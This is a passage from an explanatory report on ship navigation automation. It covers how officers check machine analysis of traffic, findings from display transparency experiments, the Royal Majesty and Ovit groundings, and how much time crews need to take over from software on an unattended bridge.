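Here m is the share of analyses that are wrong, c₁ and c₂ are the shares of those errors that a deciding officer and a supervising officer catch, and d₁ and d₂ are the rates of bad decisions by the officer and the software. As the analysis improves, m shrinks and so does the left-hand side. The argument therefore supports automating decisions later better than it supports never automating them. With good enough analysis, leaving decisions to people would be worthwhile only if they were almost as good as the software at choosing manoeuvres.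 However, the formula treats all errors as equally serious, and missing a ship may well be worse than making a clumsy turn.

### What this means for ships

None of these experiments took place on a ship's bridge or in a remote operations centre, and there are several reasons why the results might not carry over.

One is time. In the earlier crossing encounter, the ships close at about 15.6 knots and have 23 minutes until their closest approach. A 12-second delay would bring them about 100 metres closer, which hardly matters when they are several miles apart but could matter a great deal in a harbour. An officer might also lose minutes instead of seconds, because working out the traffic from scratch at sea means taking bearings and waiting for them to change.

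Failures are also likely to be much rarer at sea than in a laboratory. The automation in the air traffic experiment missed one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep looking. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and get better at detecting later ones. An officer might go months between serious errors, and could then be as likely to miss each one as the first.

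The collision regulations make it harder to leave a meaningful decision to the officer, because recognising a crossing situation already largely determines the manoeuvre. In open water, keeping "the decision" may therefore give the officer hardly any reason to study the traffic. Choosing a manoeuvre in a narrow channel with shoals and small boats requires much more thought, so the first premise is more plausible there.

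The classification societies' scales also don't match the research. In the 2014 meta-analysis, a system that only recommends an action is already past the boundary between analysis and decision-making, because it does part of the choosing for the person. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It* (2022), another simulated submarine experiment, compares an aid that recommends actions with one that carries them out, so both are past that boundary. Bureau Veritas' level A1, at which the system starts to analyse, also allows it to suggest manoeuvres. A shipowner who chooses A1 as a cautious first step may therefore already have crossed the boundary where the meta-analysis found the largest losses.

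A system that automated analysis but not decisions would show labels, predicted tracks and closest approaches, and leave the officer to work out the manoeuvre without a suggestion. Bureau Veritas' scale has no separate level for this, although a designer could easily build such a system by switching the recommendations off. NYK's system automates part of the decision because it prepares a plan, even though the officer has to approve it.

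If a company follows the usual order so that a human can check the analysis, it also has to give the officer or remote operator unprocessed information to compare it with, and enough time to do so before the ship has to turn.

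## Whether a navigator can check the machine's analysis

An officer who has the original radar picture and enough time to study it may still not notice that the software has misread the traffic. The officer might not know what a misreading looks like, or might see nothing that calls for a second look. A real check on the machine's analysis therefore depends on four conditions:

- Access to the evidence: the navigator can see information that doesn't depend on the system's conclusion, such as raw radar echoes or the view from the window.
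- Time: the navigator can gather and compare this information before the ship has to turn.
- Skill: the navigator can judge from it whether the conclusion is right, which includes knowing how the system tends to go wrong.
- A reason to doubt: something prompts the navigator to look. It can be an alarm, a detail that doesn't fit, or a routine that requires a comparison every hour even when all seems well.

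To catch the mistake in the earlier example, where an AIS message was attached to the wrong radar echo, the officer needs a clear view of the crossing ship, several minutes to take two compass bearings, and the knowledge to interpret them. The officer also needs a reason to take bearings of a ship that the display shows passing well clear. That reason is probably the hardest to find, because the mistake makes the ship look harmless.

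The navigator can catch an error only if all four conditions hold, so a weakness in one limits the value of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition holds independently in 90% of the cases in which the software is wrong. The navigator then catches 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the errors. If there is enough time in only 30% of cases, the share falls to 22%, and a perfect display would raise it only to 24%.

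### A display in three layers

Most maritime experiments on this question concern transparency, which is how much a system shows of what it has perceived, what it has concluded and what it intends to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues worked backwards through the four stages of handling information to design a display for supervising a collision avoidance system. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its decision.

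The decision layer therefore comes first. On a radar screen, it draws the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps and lists the current and next actions. In the researchers' example, the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The analysis layer colours the ship on a collision course red, and colours another ship orange because the system took it into account when planning the turn. It also marks where the supervisor's own ship has room to manoeuvre and lists the factors behind the choice of a safe speed. The acquisition layer puts a green circle around every ship the system has registered and shows the state of the sensors. There is no layer for carrying out the action, because that step involves no further information processing.

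Separating the layers can help a navigator work out what kind of mistake the system has made. If a nearby ship has a green circle but no red or orange colouring, the system has registered it and classified it as unimportant, and the navigator might respond by checking the CPA. If the ship has no circle, the system may not have registered it at all, and the navigator might take over.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what such a system was doing in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In the simpler situations, the ship could turn in any direction, while in the complex ones, obstacles such as a buoy ruled out some manoeuvres. The study also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning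 and input.

| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

The one exception to the harm done by complexity was comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. Transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic on comprehension, so navigators who could see the system's reasoning understood it well even in difficult situations. This is encouraging, because that is when a supervisor most needs to know how the system has analysed the traffic.

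The reasoning that a navigator needs to check an analysis also took longer to absorb, so better access to the evidence can leave less time for judging it. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when applying the principle to time-critical situations. Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive interface that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. This might prevent overload, but the software would then also control how much of the analysis the operator can check.

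The experiment tested whether navigators understood the system, but not whether they could tell when it was wrong. A navigator could score full marks by reporting that the system had classified an object as a buoy, without noticing that the object was a fishing boat. In the design workshop before the experiment, the researchers asked navigators how they thought the system would resolve each situation, not how they would resolve it themselves.

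The researchers' situations also left out bad weather and technical failures, and the navigator's ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship at a time. These limits kept the experiment under control but removed many of the circumstances in which a machine's analysis is likely to fail. A simulator session in which interpreting the display is the whole task also can't show what an officer does on watch at four in the morning.

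The layers in any display of this kind show only the system's own interpretation of the evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues place them over a radar picture, so an echo without a circle might be a ship that the system has overlooked. A boat that the radar misses would appear in neither the layers nor the radar picture, and the navigator would have to find it by eye or with a camera.

### Confidence figures and compliance

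A system could give the navigator a reason to doubt by showing a confidence level for each conclusion. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested whether this would help people match their reliance on an aid to its quality. In a simple simulated collision avoidance task, a highly reliable but imperfect aid recommended manoeuvres, and some recommendations came with a single measure of confidence based on the encounter's actual difficulty.

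Following the aid led to greater, and therefore safer, passing distances. But the confidence measure neither increased overall compliance nor made the manoeuvres safer.

Overall compliance may not show whether a confidence measure is useful. A useful measure should make people follow the aid more when confidence is high and less when it is low, and these changes could cancel out in the average. The finding on safety is more informative, because people who had learned to reject bad recommendations should have passed other ships at safer distances. Even so, a highly reliable aid makes few bad recommendations, so any improvement would have been small and hard to detect.

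One plausible explanation is that a confidence figure gives an officer a reason to doubt the analysis but no evidence to check it against. A figure of 60% might reflect a blurred camera image or uncertainty about whether the other ship will turn. An officer would look out of the window in the first case and use the radio in the second, but the number doesn't show which case applies.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports two experiments with a simplified nautical task. In the first, the instructions explained in advance which features of an encounter the aid used for its recommendations. People who had this explanation complied more with the recommendations and performed better.

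In earlier work with an aid called Caskade, participants had learned a procedure of turning right to pass behind the other ship, and they followed the aid much less often when it recommended turning left to pass in front. For the 2025 experiments, the researchers built the procedure into the aid's calculations and the scoring, and compliance rose substantially. They also changed the instructions, so comparing the experiments doesn't show how much the explanation contributed to the rise.

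The earlier participants performed worse because they resisted good advice, but they compared it with a rule they had learned separately, as a checker should, and had reason to doubt it when the two conflicted. A ship's officer who knows the collision regulations should be equally wary of advice to cross ahead of another ship. Higher compliance is good when the aid is right, but it doesn't show that people have become better at noticing the aid's mistakes.

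*Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of autonomous road vehicles, with a median of 40 participants. Explanations generally increased trust, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and they significantly improved understanding wherever researchers tested it. The review found a notable lack of validation for ships. Even if the effect does carry over, greater trust is useful only when the system is trustworthy. A navigator who receives a convincing explanation of a mistaken analysis might not look out of the window to check it.

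### Judging a suggested route in a minute

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, came closer to the situation of an operator who has to judge doubtful advice. They put seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea, in a full bridge simulator. The students had to imagine they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships that they couldn't follow in detail. When a ship's system needed a person to verify its plan, the student went to the simulated bridge and found a suggested route on the electronic chart. The ship would follow it unless the student intervened.

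The students had access to the evidence through radar, a view of the surroundings and two electronic charts, but they had much less time to use it. They had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre, and a ship making 12 knots travels about 370 metres in that time. Sixty seconds may be enough to recognise a simple crossing, but not to take a bearing, wait three minutes and take another.

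Each student completed eight scenarios based on real traffic around a ferry route in a Norwegian fjord. An experienced navigator prepared the suggestions and deliberately made four of the eight worse than they could have been, though none would have caused a collision. Afterwards, two of the seven students said no suggestion had been misleading.

The students marked their other answers on a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0% to 100%. On average, the students rated their understanding of the reasoning behind the suggestions at 59%, but their understanding of how the system built up its picture of the situation at only 40%, with individual answers ranging from 11% to 69%. They rated how comfortable they would be relying on the system for critical decisions at 44% on average. They still rated the overall experience at 74%, and all of them thought such a system would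 be helpful.

Five students found the suggestions much harder to understand when the system had taken more than one ship into account. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. Students thought the route turned to port to pass ahead of both. They misread it even though they could see both the route and the traffic. An officer who misreads a plan like this might reject a safe manoeuvre or approve a dangerous one.

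All seven students asked for a way to run the situation forward and see the outcome. Three wanted the system to mark the ships it had considered, much as van de Merwe and colleagues' analysis layer does, and four wanted to know which collision rules it had applied. Another proposal was an animation with two windows, one showing the suggested manoeuvre and the other what would happen without it. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) is about a related approach, contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative.

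Madsen and colleagues describe their simulations as preliminary, and the averages are rough because only seven students took part. The ratings also come from the students' own judgement. Madsen and colleagues don't report how often the students replaced a poor suggestion with a better one, which would be a more direct measure of checking.

### The Royal Majesty

Accident reports describe what navigators did on real watches, but investigators start work because a ship has run aground. They rarely hear about voyages on which an officer noticed the same fault and corrected it. Ten groundings could come from 20 faults or from 20,000, so the reports can explain how a check failed but not how often checks fail.

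The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening, it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

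The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart within about an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. This estimate didn't allow for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters, but it was in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected it.

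The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that marker, because they expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or keep repeating the same one. The autopilot accepted the estimates and steered by them. A map on the radar display continued to show the ship on its planned track.

The receiver and the autopilot were therefore doing nearly all the analysis of where the ship was. The officers copied the position onto a paper chart every hour and were supposed to compare it with other instruments, buoys and lights. Several things could have revealed the error:

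| Possible warning | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| Position alarm on the autopilot | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The officers took them from the same GPS receiver. |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | The officers didn't compare it with the GPS carefully enough to find the error. |
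| Echo sounder alarm | Its limit was 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres. |
| Radar | The second officer used a range of 6 miles. At 12 miles, the screen would have shown Nantucket. |
| Buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | The chief officer mistook another buoy on the radar for it, and glare kept him from confirming it by eye. |
| Lookouts' reports of red lights, then of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. |

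The officers had access to the evidence, although the equipment's layout made some of it inconvenient to reach. They also had plenty of time to check it. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour. Officers expected the GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so a comparison in the first hour or two might have looked normal. If the drift was steady, the two positions would have been nearly 12 miles apart by noon the next day. The NTSB estimates that even on the last evening, a properly set echo sounder alarm might have given the second officer up to 40 minutes' warning.

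Skill is harder to assess. The officers testified that they knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant. But the second officer had received only three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered his many other duties, and had probably had little practice dealing with malfunctions.

For most of the voyage, the officers had no reason to doubt the GPS position. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years. Earlier interruptions had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm, and the officers had learned to switch modes until the signal returned. These successful responses, which the report mentions only as background to the failure, may have taught the officers to treat the lack of an alarm as a sign that the position was good. The NTSB compares this to a pattern that the researchers Wiener and Curry described in aviation in 1980, in which people rely on a backup warning and stop watching the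 main indicator.

By the last evening there were good reasons to doubt the GPS position, but the second officer explained one of them away. He told the master that he had seen the second buoy in the traffic lanes, although he hadn't. He later testified that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked up the buoy. He trusted the GPS position and used it to explain why he hadn't seen the buoy. Checking the position would have meant treating the missed sighting as evidence that it might be wrong.

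The NTSB named over-reliance on the automated features as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. Over-reliance means depending on a system so much that one no longer properly considers other evidence. It is hard to spot in advance because an officer who stops comparing two instruments looks efficient as long as the instruments keep agreeing.

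A fixed routine would have been a better safeguard than asking the officers to be more suspicious. The company could have required them to write down the GPS and Loran-C positions side by side every hour and call the master if the gap exceeded a set distance. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers design the bridge system to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew to differences. An hourly plot based on a single receiver cannot reveal that receiver's error because it uses the same faulty position.

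### The Ovit

The machine's analysis was wrong on the *Royal Majesty*, but on the tanker *Ovit* the software correctly identified the danger and the officers didn't understand its warning.

The *Ovit* was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi when it ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait at 04:34 on 18 September 2013. The planned route led directly over the bank. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) later examined the electronic chart system. According to the MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), the system's route check page listed the risk of grounding on the bank.

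An inexperienced third officer had drawn the route and looked for dangers by scrolling along it on the screen. The master didn't check it before departure, and the chief officer didn't check the route ahead when he took over the watch. The software compared the route and the ship's position with the charted depths, using limits that people had entered or left at their defaults. The chief officer used the display only to see whether the ship was following the route, and nobody on watch was checking whether the route was safe.

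The safety functions were in a poor state:

- The safety contour, a depth line that separates safe from possibly unsafe water, was at the factory default of 30 metres. The company's formula gave (7.9 + 1) × 1.5, or 13.35 metres, based on the ship's draught and how much deeper it sat when moving. The system would then have used the next deeper line on the chart, at 20 metres.
- The permitted distance from the planned track was zero, so the off-track alarm was useless.
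- The option to highlight dangers ahead was on "never", which almost certainly disabled the mandatory safety contour alarm.
- The chart on display had a scale of 1:350,000, although a chart at 1:45,000 was available. A pattern of bars on the screen indicated that important detail might be missing.
- The audible alarm made no sound because its output port had no configuration. MAIB couldn't establish whether it had ever worked or whether someone had tampered with it.

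The crew had enough time here too. In a reconstruction, the lights on the buoys marking the bank became visible at 5 miles, about 25 minutes before the grounding. The deck cadet on lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but didn't identify or report them. In the reconstruction, the ship then passed over a charted depth of 13 metres at 04:27, which triggered a grounding alarm with seven minutes left. On the *Ovit*, an alarm of this kind could appear only as a message on the screen, so the chief officer had to look at the screen and understand the message.

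The chart settings reduced his access to the evidence, but he could still have looked out of the window or changed the chart. Skill was the condition most clearly lacking. All the deck officers had attended a general course on electronic charts and another on this particular system. Yet when investigators showed them the route check page, they thought "no alarms" meant that the route had no hazards, when it actually referred to the data coming into the system. The master had been embarrassed to ask questions in a class with junior officers, and MAIB concluded that he gained little from the course.

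The officers relied too little on the machine's analysis. They trusted a line that one of them had drawn and overlooked the software's warning about it. After the ship stopped, the chief officer assumed it had an engine problem and took 19 minutes to realise it was aground.

A working audible alarm would have given him a stronger reason to doubt, but it might not have been enough without the right settings. The safety contour was set at 30 metres, so the ship routinely crossed it in water that was deep enough, and an off-track limit of zero would have produced constant warnings that he might have learned to ignore.

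MAIB investigated similar cases before and after the *Ovit*. The *CSL Thames* ran aground in 2011 while the audible alarm on its electronic chart wasn't working. MAIB (2017) found that the route of the *Muros* led across Haisborough Sand even though the system had automatically generated warnings about it. The second officer had revised the route less than three hours before the grounding, and the master hadn't seen the new version. These cases show that the problem recurred, but not how often other crews read the same kind of warning correctly.

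Dover Coastguard also had a chance to prevent the *Ovit*'s grounding. An alarm sounded there at 04:11 because the ship was heading for the bank. The operator on duty was speaking to another vessel by radio and selected "authorise", which silenced the alarm and stopped it from sounding again as the ship got closer. The operator wasn't qualified for the role, had no supervisor in the room and had received no specific training in the alerting system. The operator had a reason to doubt the ship's course and 23 minutes to act before the ship grounded, but didn't ask the *Ovit* whether it was on the bank until 04:49. An operator in a remote operations centre who looks after several ships could face the same difficulty when one ship needs help while the operator is dealing with another.

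## Changing who does the analysis during a voyage

The *Royal Majesty* and the *Ovit* each had an officer on the bridge throughout the approach to the grounding, who could have reassessed the situation at any moment. Several companies now want to leave the bridge empty for hours at a time. The software would do all the analysis during those hours, and a person would have to reach the bridge before checking its work.

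Autonomy scales mostly describe handovers from one generation of ships to the next. A company that replaces an old ship with one whose software labels the traffic has years to compare systems and train its officers, but a handover during a voyage may take minutes. For example, the software might analyse the traffic in mid-ocean, an officer might take over at the edge of a fog bank, and the software might resume the analysis that evening.

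These short handovers happen when a condition such as wind or traffic reaches the limit set by the operational envelope and the system calls a person.

### B ZERO's watch-free bridge

The German project B ZERO, led by the Hamburg maritime research centre Fraunhofer CML, developed a system for leaving a cargo ship's bridge unattended for up to eight hours while the crew stayed on board. According to the centre's *Project Description*, this would free the officers for other activities. The project's partners included a shipowner, equipment makers and Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency. The engineering company ABB had already outlined a "conditionally and periodically unmanned bridge" in *B0*.

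*Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) describes the software as an automated officer of the watch, with duties derived from those of a human officer. It passes through the same four stages. In the crossing encounter, it would collect the radar echo and the AIS message, work out that the ships are getting too close, choose a turn and carry it out through the automatic steering. It would also keep checking whether the ship was still inside its envelope, an extra analysis that a conventional watch doesn't need.

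To define the envelope, the researchers searched the literature, sent a questionnaire to six project partners and discussed the answers in two workshops. Four of the six had nautical experience, with an average of 14 years at sea. The preliminary result has 15 factors:

| What the system tracks | Limit | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluate |
| Pitch angle | 25° or more | Evaluate |
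| Roll period, pitch period, speed, distance from the planned track | Not yet set | Evaluate |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | Take over |
| | 0.7 times the expected depth or less | Evaluate |
| Time until an area marked as unsuitable | 12 minutes or less | Take over |
| Deviation from the scheduled arrival at the next waypoint | 15 minutes or more | Take over |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | Take over |
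| CPA and TCPA when the officer's ship must give way | 1.5 miles and 12 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| CPA and TCPA when the other ship must give way | 1.5 miles and 15 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| Loss of a radar target | Within 12 miles, with no AIS data | Evaluate |
| Wind | Beaufort 8 or more | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 miles or less | Evaluate |
| Equipment | Failure of radar, AIS, GPS, steering gear or another listed system | Take over |

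"Take over" means the officer must assume the watch at once. "Evaluate" means the officer comes to the bridge, studies the situation and decides who should be in control. In a close encounter, the system offers several manoeuvres, and the officer can choose one and leave the system in charge. For those few minutes they share the analysis, and the officer mainly checks the system's work.

Some of the limits are very cautious. Requiring more than 50 metres of water under the keel rules out most of the southern North Sea. Others seem inconsistent, since running 15 minutes off schedule forces a takeover while fog only requires an evaluation. Ugé and Hochgeschurz admit that the envelope still reflects human abilities more than the system's, and that it isn't yet clear how the system could measure visibility. A limit won't trigger a call if nothing on board can measure the condition it covers.

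The officers also do part of the analysis before the voyage begins. When they plan the route, they mark each phase as suitable or unsuitable for autonomous operation. Shallow waters, areas with a vessel traffic service (a kind of traffic control for ships), dangerous areas and areas where they expect bad weather are unsuitable. The system hands over the watch before the ship enters one of them. The master can also adjust many of the limits, because a worrying roll on one ship may be normal on another. This flexibility is sensible, but it means a mistake made in port can leave the bridge empty where an officer should be on watch.

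A more serious weakness is that several of the factors depend on the system's own analysis. If the system attaches an AIS message to the wrong echo and calculates that a ship will pass 3 miles away, the 1.5-mile limit won't trigger a call. The rule about lost radar targets is a useful exception because it responds to missing data, but it covers only targets the radar has already picked up.

The partners also used the envelope to grade autonomy. They plot a ship's limits on the axes of a spider chart, and a larger enclosed area means more autonomy. This grade is a poor substitute for the list of limits. As the partners point out, a ship with moderate limits everywhere can get the same grade as one with some wide and some narrow limits. The grade also depends on the order of the axes. With five axes and scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the area is 36% larger when the three high scores are adjacent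 than when a low score separates one of them from the other two.

Hoppe Marine's *schiff hafen 06 2021* (2021) reports that the partners commissioned the project's sensors on the ship *MOL Glide*. Two years later, Fraunhofer CML (2023) called the implementation successful, though it led the project and so is not a neutral judge. It describes a new display that presents all the important information to an officer who takes over.

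The partners also describe the officer's role slightly differently. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO* describes officers moving to a monitoring role while also focusing on other tasks. An officer who monitors the traffic from a cabin screen is still partly on watch and should be able to take over quickly, but the same eight-hour limit applies to one who is inspecting lifeboats and doesn't know what the traffic is doing.

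### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a similar arrangement for a very large ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) lists them as the ship's operator Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation software company Avikus, and ABS. The bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage.

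Avikus will define how the navigation system should operate, the shipbuilder will work out what to change in the ship's design, and ABS will review safety and check for conflicts with existing rules. Polaris will supply data from real voyages, including its crews' response times. The company wants to use the data to quantify the boundary between human and automated operation. This could improve on B ZERO's method, because a questionnaire shows what experienced people think is safe but not how fast a particular crew reaches the bridge.

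An ore carrier is a good candidate because it spends much of its time far from land and other ships. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the study also tests whether the technology can reduce labour hours. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the MASS Code. Avikus has an interest in saying so, but *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023) also considers the unmanned bridge a likely use of the technology.

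The June agreement covers a concept study, not a trial at sea. The partners plan to publish the result as a technical document and use the gaps they find to guide later development.

### Whether there is enough time to take over

A label such as A3 or "supervised autonomy" shows that a person can intervene, but not how long they have to do so. The same label could apply to a ship whose officer has half an hour and to one whose officer has 30 seconds. Rødseth (2018), in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, notes that the complexity of a voyage and the level of autonomy both vary along the way. He therefore wants designers to define the envelope for each time and position in the voyage.

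Rødseth and Wennersberg later turned the problem into a condition with two quantities. The maximum response time is how long a person needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. The minimum deadline is how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it won't need a person. Nobody has to watch the system as long as

minimum deadline > maximum response time

A central distinction in the IMO's four degrees of autonomy is whether the crew is on board or ashore. In this account, that matters only because it changes the response time.

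The crossing ship shows how the condition works. It is 6 miles away, and TCPA is 23 minutes. Assume that the officer's ship has to begin its manoeuvre at least 8 minutes before the closest approach, and that the officer needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the traffic. Both figures are assumptions, and they would differ between a ferry and an ore carrier. If the system calls the officer as soon as it detects the other ship, then

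deadline = 23 − 8 = 15 minutes

time to spare = 15 − 10 = 5 minutes

These 5 minutes also have to cover any delay before the call, such as the time the radar takes to establish the other ship's course.

Now suppose the system first detects a ship on the same bearing at 3 miles, half the distance, with the speeds unchanged. TCPA is then 11.5 minutes and the deadline is 3.5 minutes. The officer is ready to act 6.5 minutes too late, although the software, the crew and the autonomy level are the same as before. Under these assumptions, the system has to detect such a ship at 4.7 miles or more.

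A system can't calculate a deadline for a ship it hasn't detected, so designers have to apply the condition to the hardest-to-detect target the unattended ship is likely to meet. They also have to allow for ships that change course. If a vessel due to pass 4 miles away turns towards the unattended ship, the deadline may shrink from an hour to a few minutes.

Because of the response time, the system also has to call before it reaches the edge of what it can handle. Rødseth and Wennersberg use the term "constrained autonomy" for operation within this smaller set of conditions. Between the smaller set and the edge, the automation still works, but it doesn't know how long it can continue, so a person has to pay constant attention. (They reserve "operational envelope" for everything that the system and the people can handle together, which is a wider meaning than the one used here.)

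B ZERO meets this requirement better for some limits than for others. It gives the officer some warning by handing over 12 minutes before the ship reaches an unsuitable area. But it calls the officer about wind only once it reaches Beaufort 8, and about the radar only once it has failed. If the software couldn't cope with either condition, the officer would have no time to take over. Designers could use a forecast to time the call for a slow change such as rising wind, but for a sudden failure they need a second radar or some other way to keep the ship safe until the officer arrives.

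Rødseth also describes a fallback, an automatic action that the system starts if nobody responds within a set time. It should bring the ship to an acceptably safe state. As a last resort, the system might drop the anchor or shut down the engine.

Even a fallback that seems cautious, such as slowing down, can depend on a correct analysis. In the crossing example, the other ship is on course to pass about half a mile behind the officer's ship. If the system responds to the officer's silence by slowing from 12 knots to 10 while the ships are 6 miles apart, the CPA falls to zero, which puts the ships on a collision course.

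### How long people need

Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a remote operations centre could very likely take over in less than a minute. They base this partly on driving experiments, which suggest that seven seconds may be enough in a car, though they acknowledge that ships are different. They suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep on board. Less than a minute seems optimistic for a complicated encounter, since that is too short to watch a bearing change.

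The 10 minutes in the example is longer than the average time masters say they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners. For a master, a ship run by a junior officer is somewhat like an autonomous one, because it needs no attention until somebody calls. The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced masters didn't report shorter times.

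A 10-minute assumption is therefore long for an average master but matches the slowest answer for an emergency. The slowest answer is more relevant because Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition uses the maximum response time. The table shows the crossing encounter with several response times, still assuming that the manoeuvre must begin 8 minutes before the closest approach.

| Who takes over | Response time | Time to spare, detection at 6 miles | Time to spare, detection at 3 miles | Shortest detection distance that works |
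|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at a console ashore | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.4 miles |
| Average master in an emergency | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 2.9 miles |
| Officer in the example | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes too late | 4.7 miles |
| Crew asleep on board | 20 minutes | 5 minutes too late | 16.5 minutes too late | 7.3 miles |

By the same reasoning, B ZERO's 12-minute limit for a give-way encounter leaves the officer 4 minutes to respond. That is enough for the average master in the survey but not for the slowest. The system should normally have turned the ship before this point, so the call is a backup.

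In the most stressful call they could remember, the masters needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available. These calls were most often about collision avoidance. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that junior officers may have called too late. Software that calls the master at a fixed limit would avoid delays caused by an officer's embarrassment, provided it detects the danger.

The masters relied heavily on the person who called them. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's messages and alarms effective. An empty bridge would have no officer to explain the situation, so the average of about 3 minutes may be too short for a handover from a machine.

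The survey's sample is small, the times come from memory, and the masters judged for themselves when they had understood the situation. A master who took control after three minutes with a wrong idea of the traffic would probably still have answered "three minutes". Better figures may come from the Polaris study and from a project at the Dutch maritime institute MARIN. MARIN is working with seafarers to define when shorter watch hours would be safe, and the project includes the time people need to "regain cognition".

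### Switching different stages in an experiment

Time may not be the only problem. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), published by NASA, tested whether it matters which stage of the work switches between person and machine.

Forty students, in five groups of eight, had to clear simulated aircraft for landing before the aircraft collided or reached the centre of a radar screen. They could see only the part of the screen inside a small window that they moved around. They also had to watch a gauge and correct it when the pointer strayed. When a student did badly on the gauge, the researchers took this as a sign of overload and switched on some automated help with the aircraft. They switched it off when the score recovered, and gave no warning either time.

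Each of four groups received help with one stage, and the fifth worked entirely by hand:

- Acquisition: the window moved by itself to find aircraft.
- Analysis: a table listed every aircraft with its speed, its distance and whether it might collide.
- Decision: a table sorted the aircraft by priority.
- Action: the student needed one click to clear an aircraft instead of two.

While the help was on, students with the analysis table did significantly worse on the gauge than those with help for acquisition or action. They also switched between manual and automated work less often than the action group. The help was meant to reduce their workload, but the table probably kept them busy by giving them more to read and think about, so their gauge scores didn't recover and the help stayed on.

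Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better when sensing and action tasks switch between manual and automated control than when analysis and decision tasks do. The results support this more strongly for analysis than for decisions. The decision and sensing groups didn't differ significantly in time spent in automated mode or number of switches, and the differences in how many aircraft students cleared with automated help were only marginally significant.

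The experiment also tested something slightly different from a takeover at sea. The analysis group had difficulty while the automation was on, and gauge scores during manual work didn't differ significantly between the groups. The results are therefore better evidence of the burden of using an analysis aid that switches on and off than of the difficulty of regaining awareness of the situation after the aid has stopped. The table also listed the aircraft in random order, which left much of the analysis to the students, whereas an officer called to an empty bridge takes over from software that has done all the analysis without the officer seeing any of it.

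If the system calls an overloaded officer and fills the screen with every vessel it has analysed, the display may add to the officer's workload when they have the least time.

### Deciding who takes over

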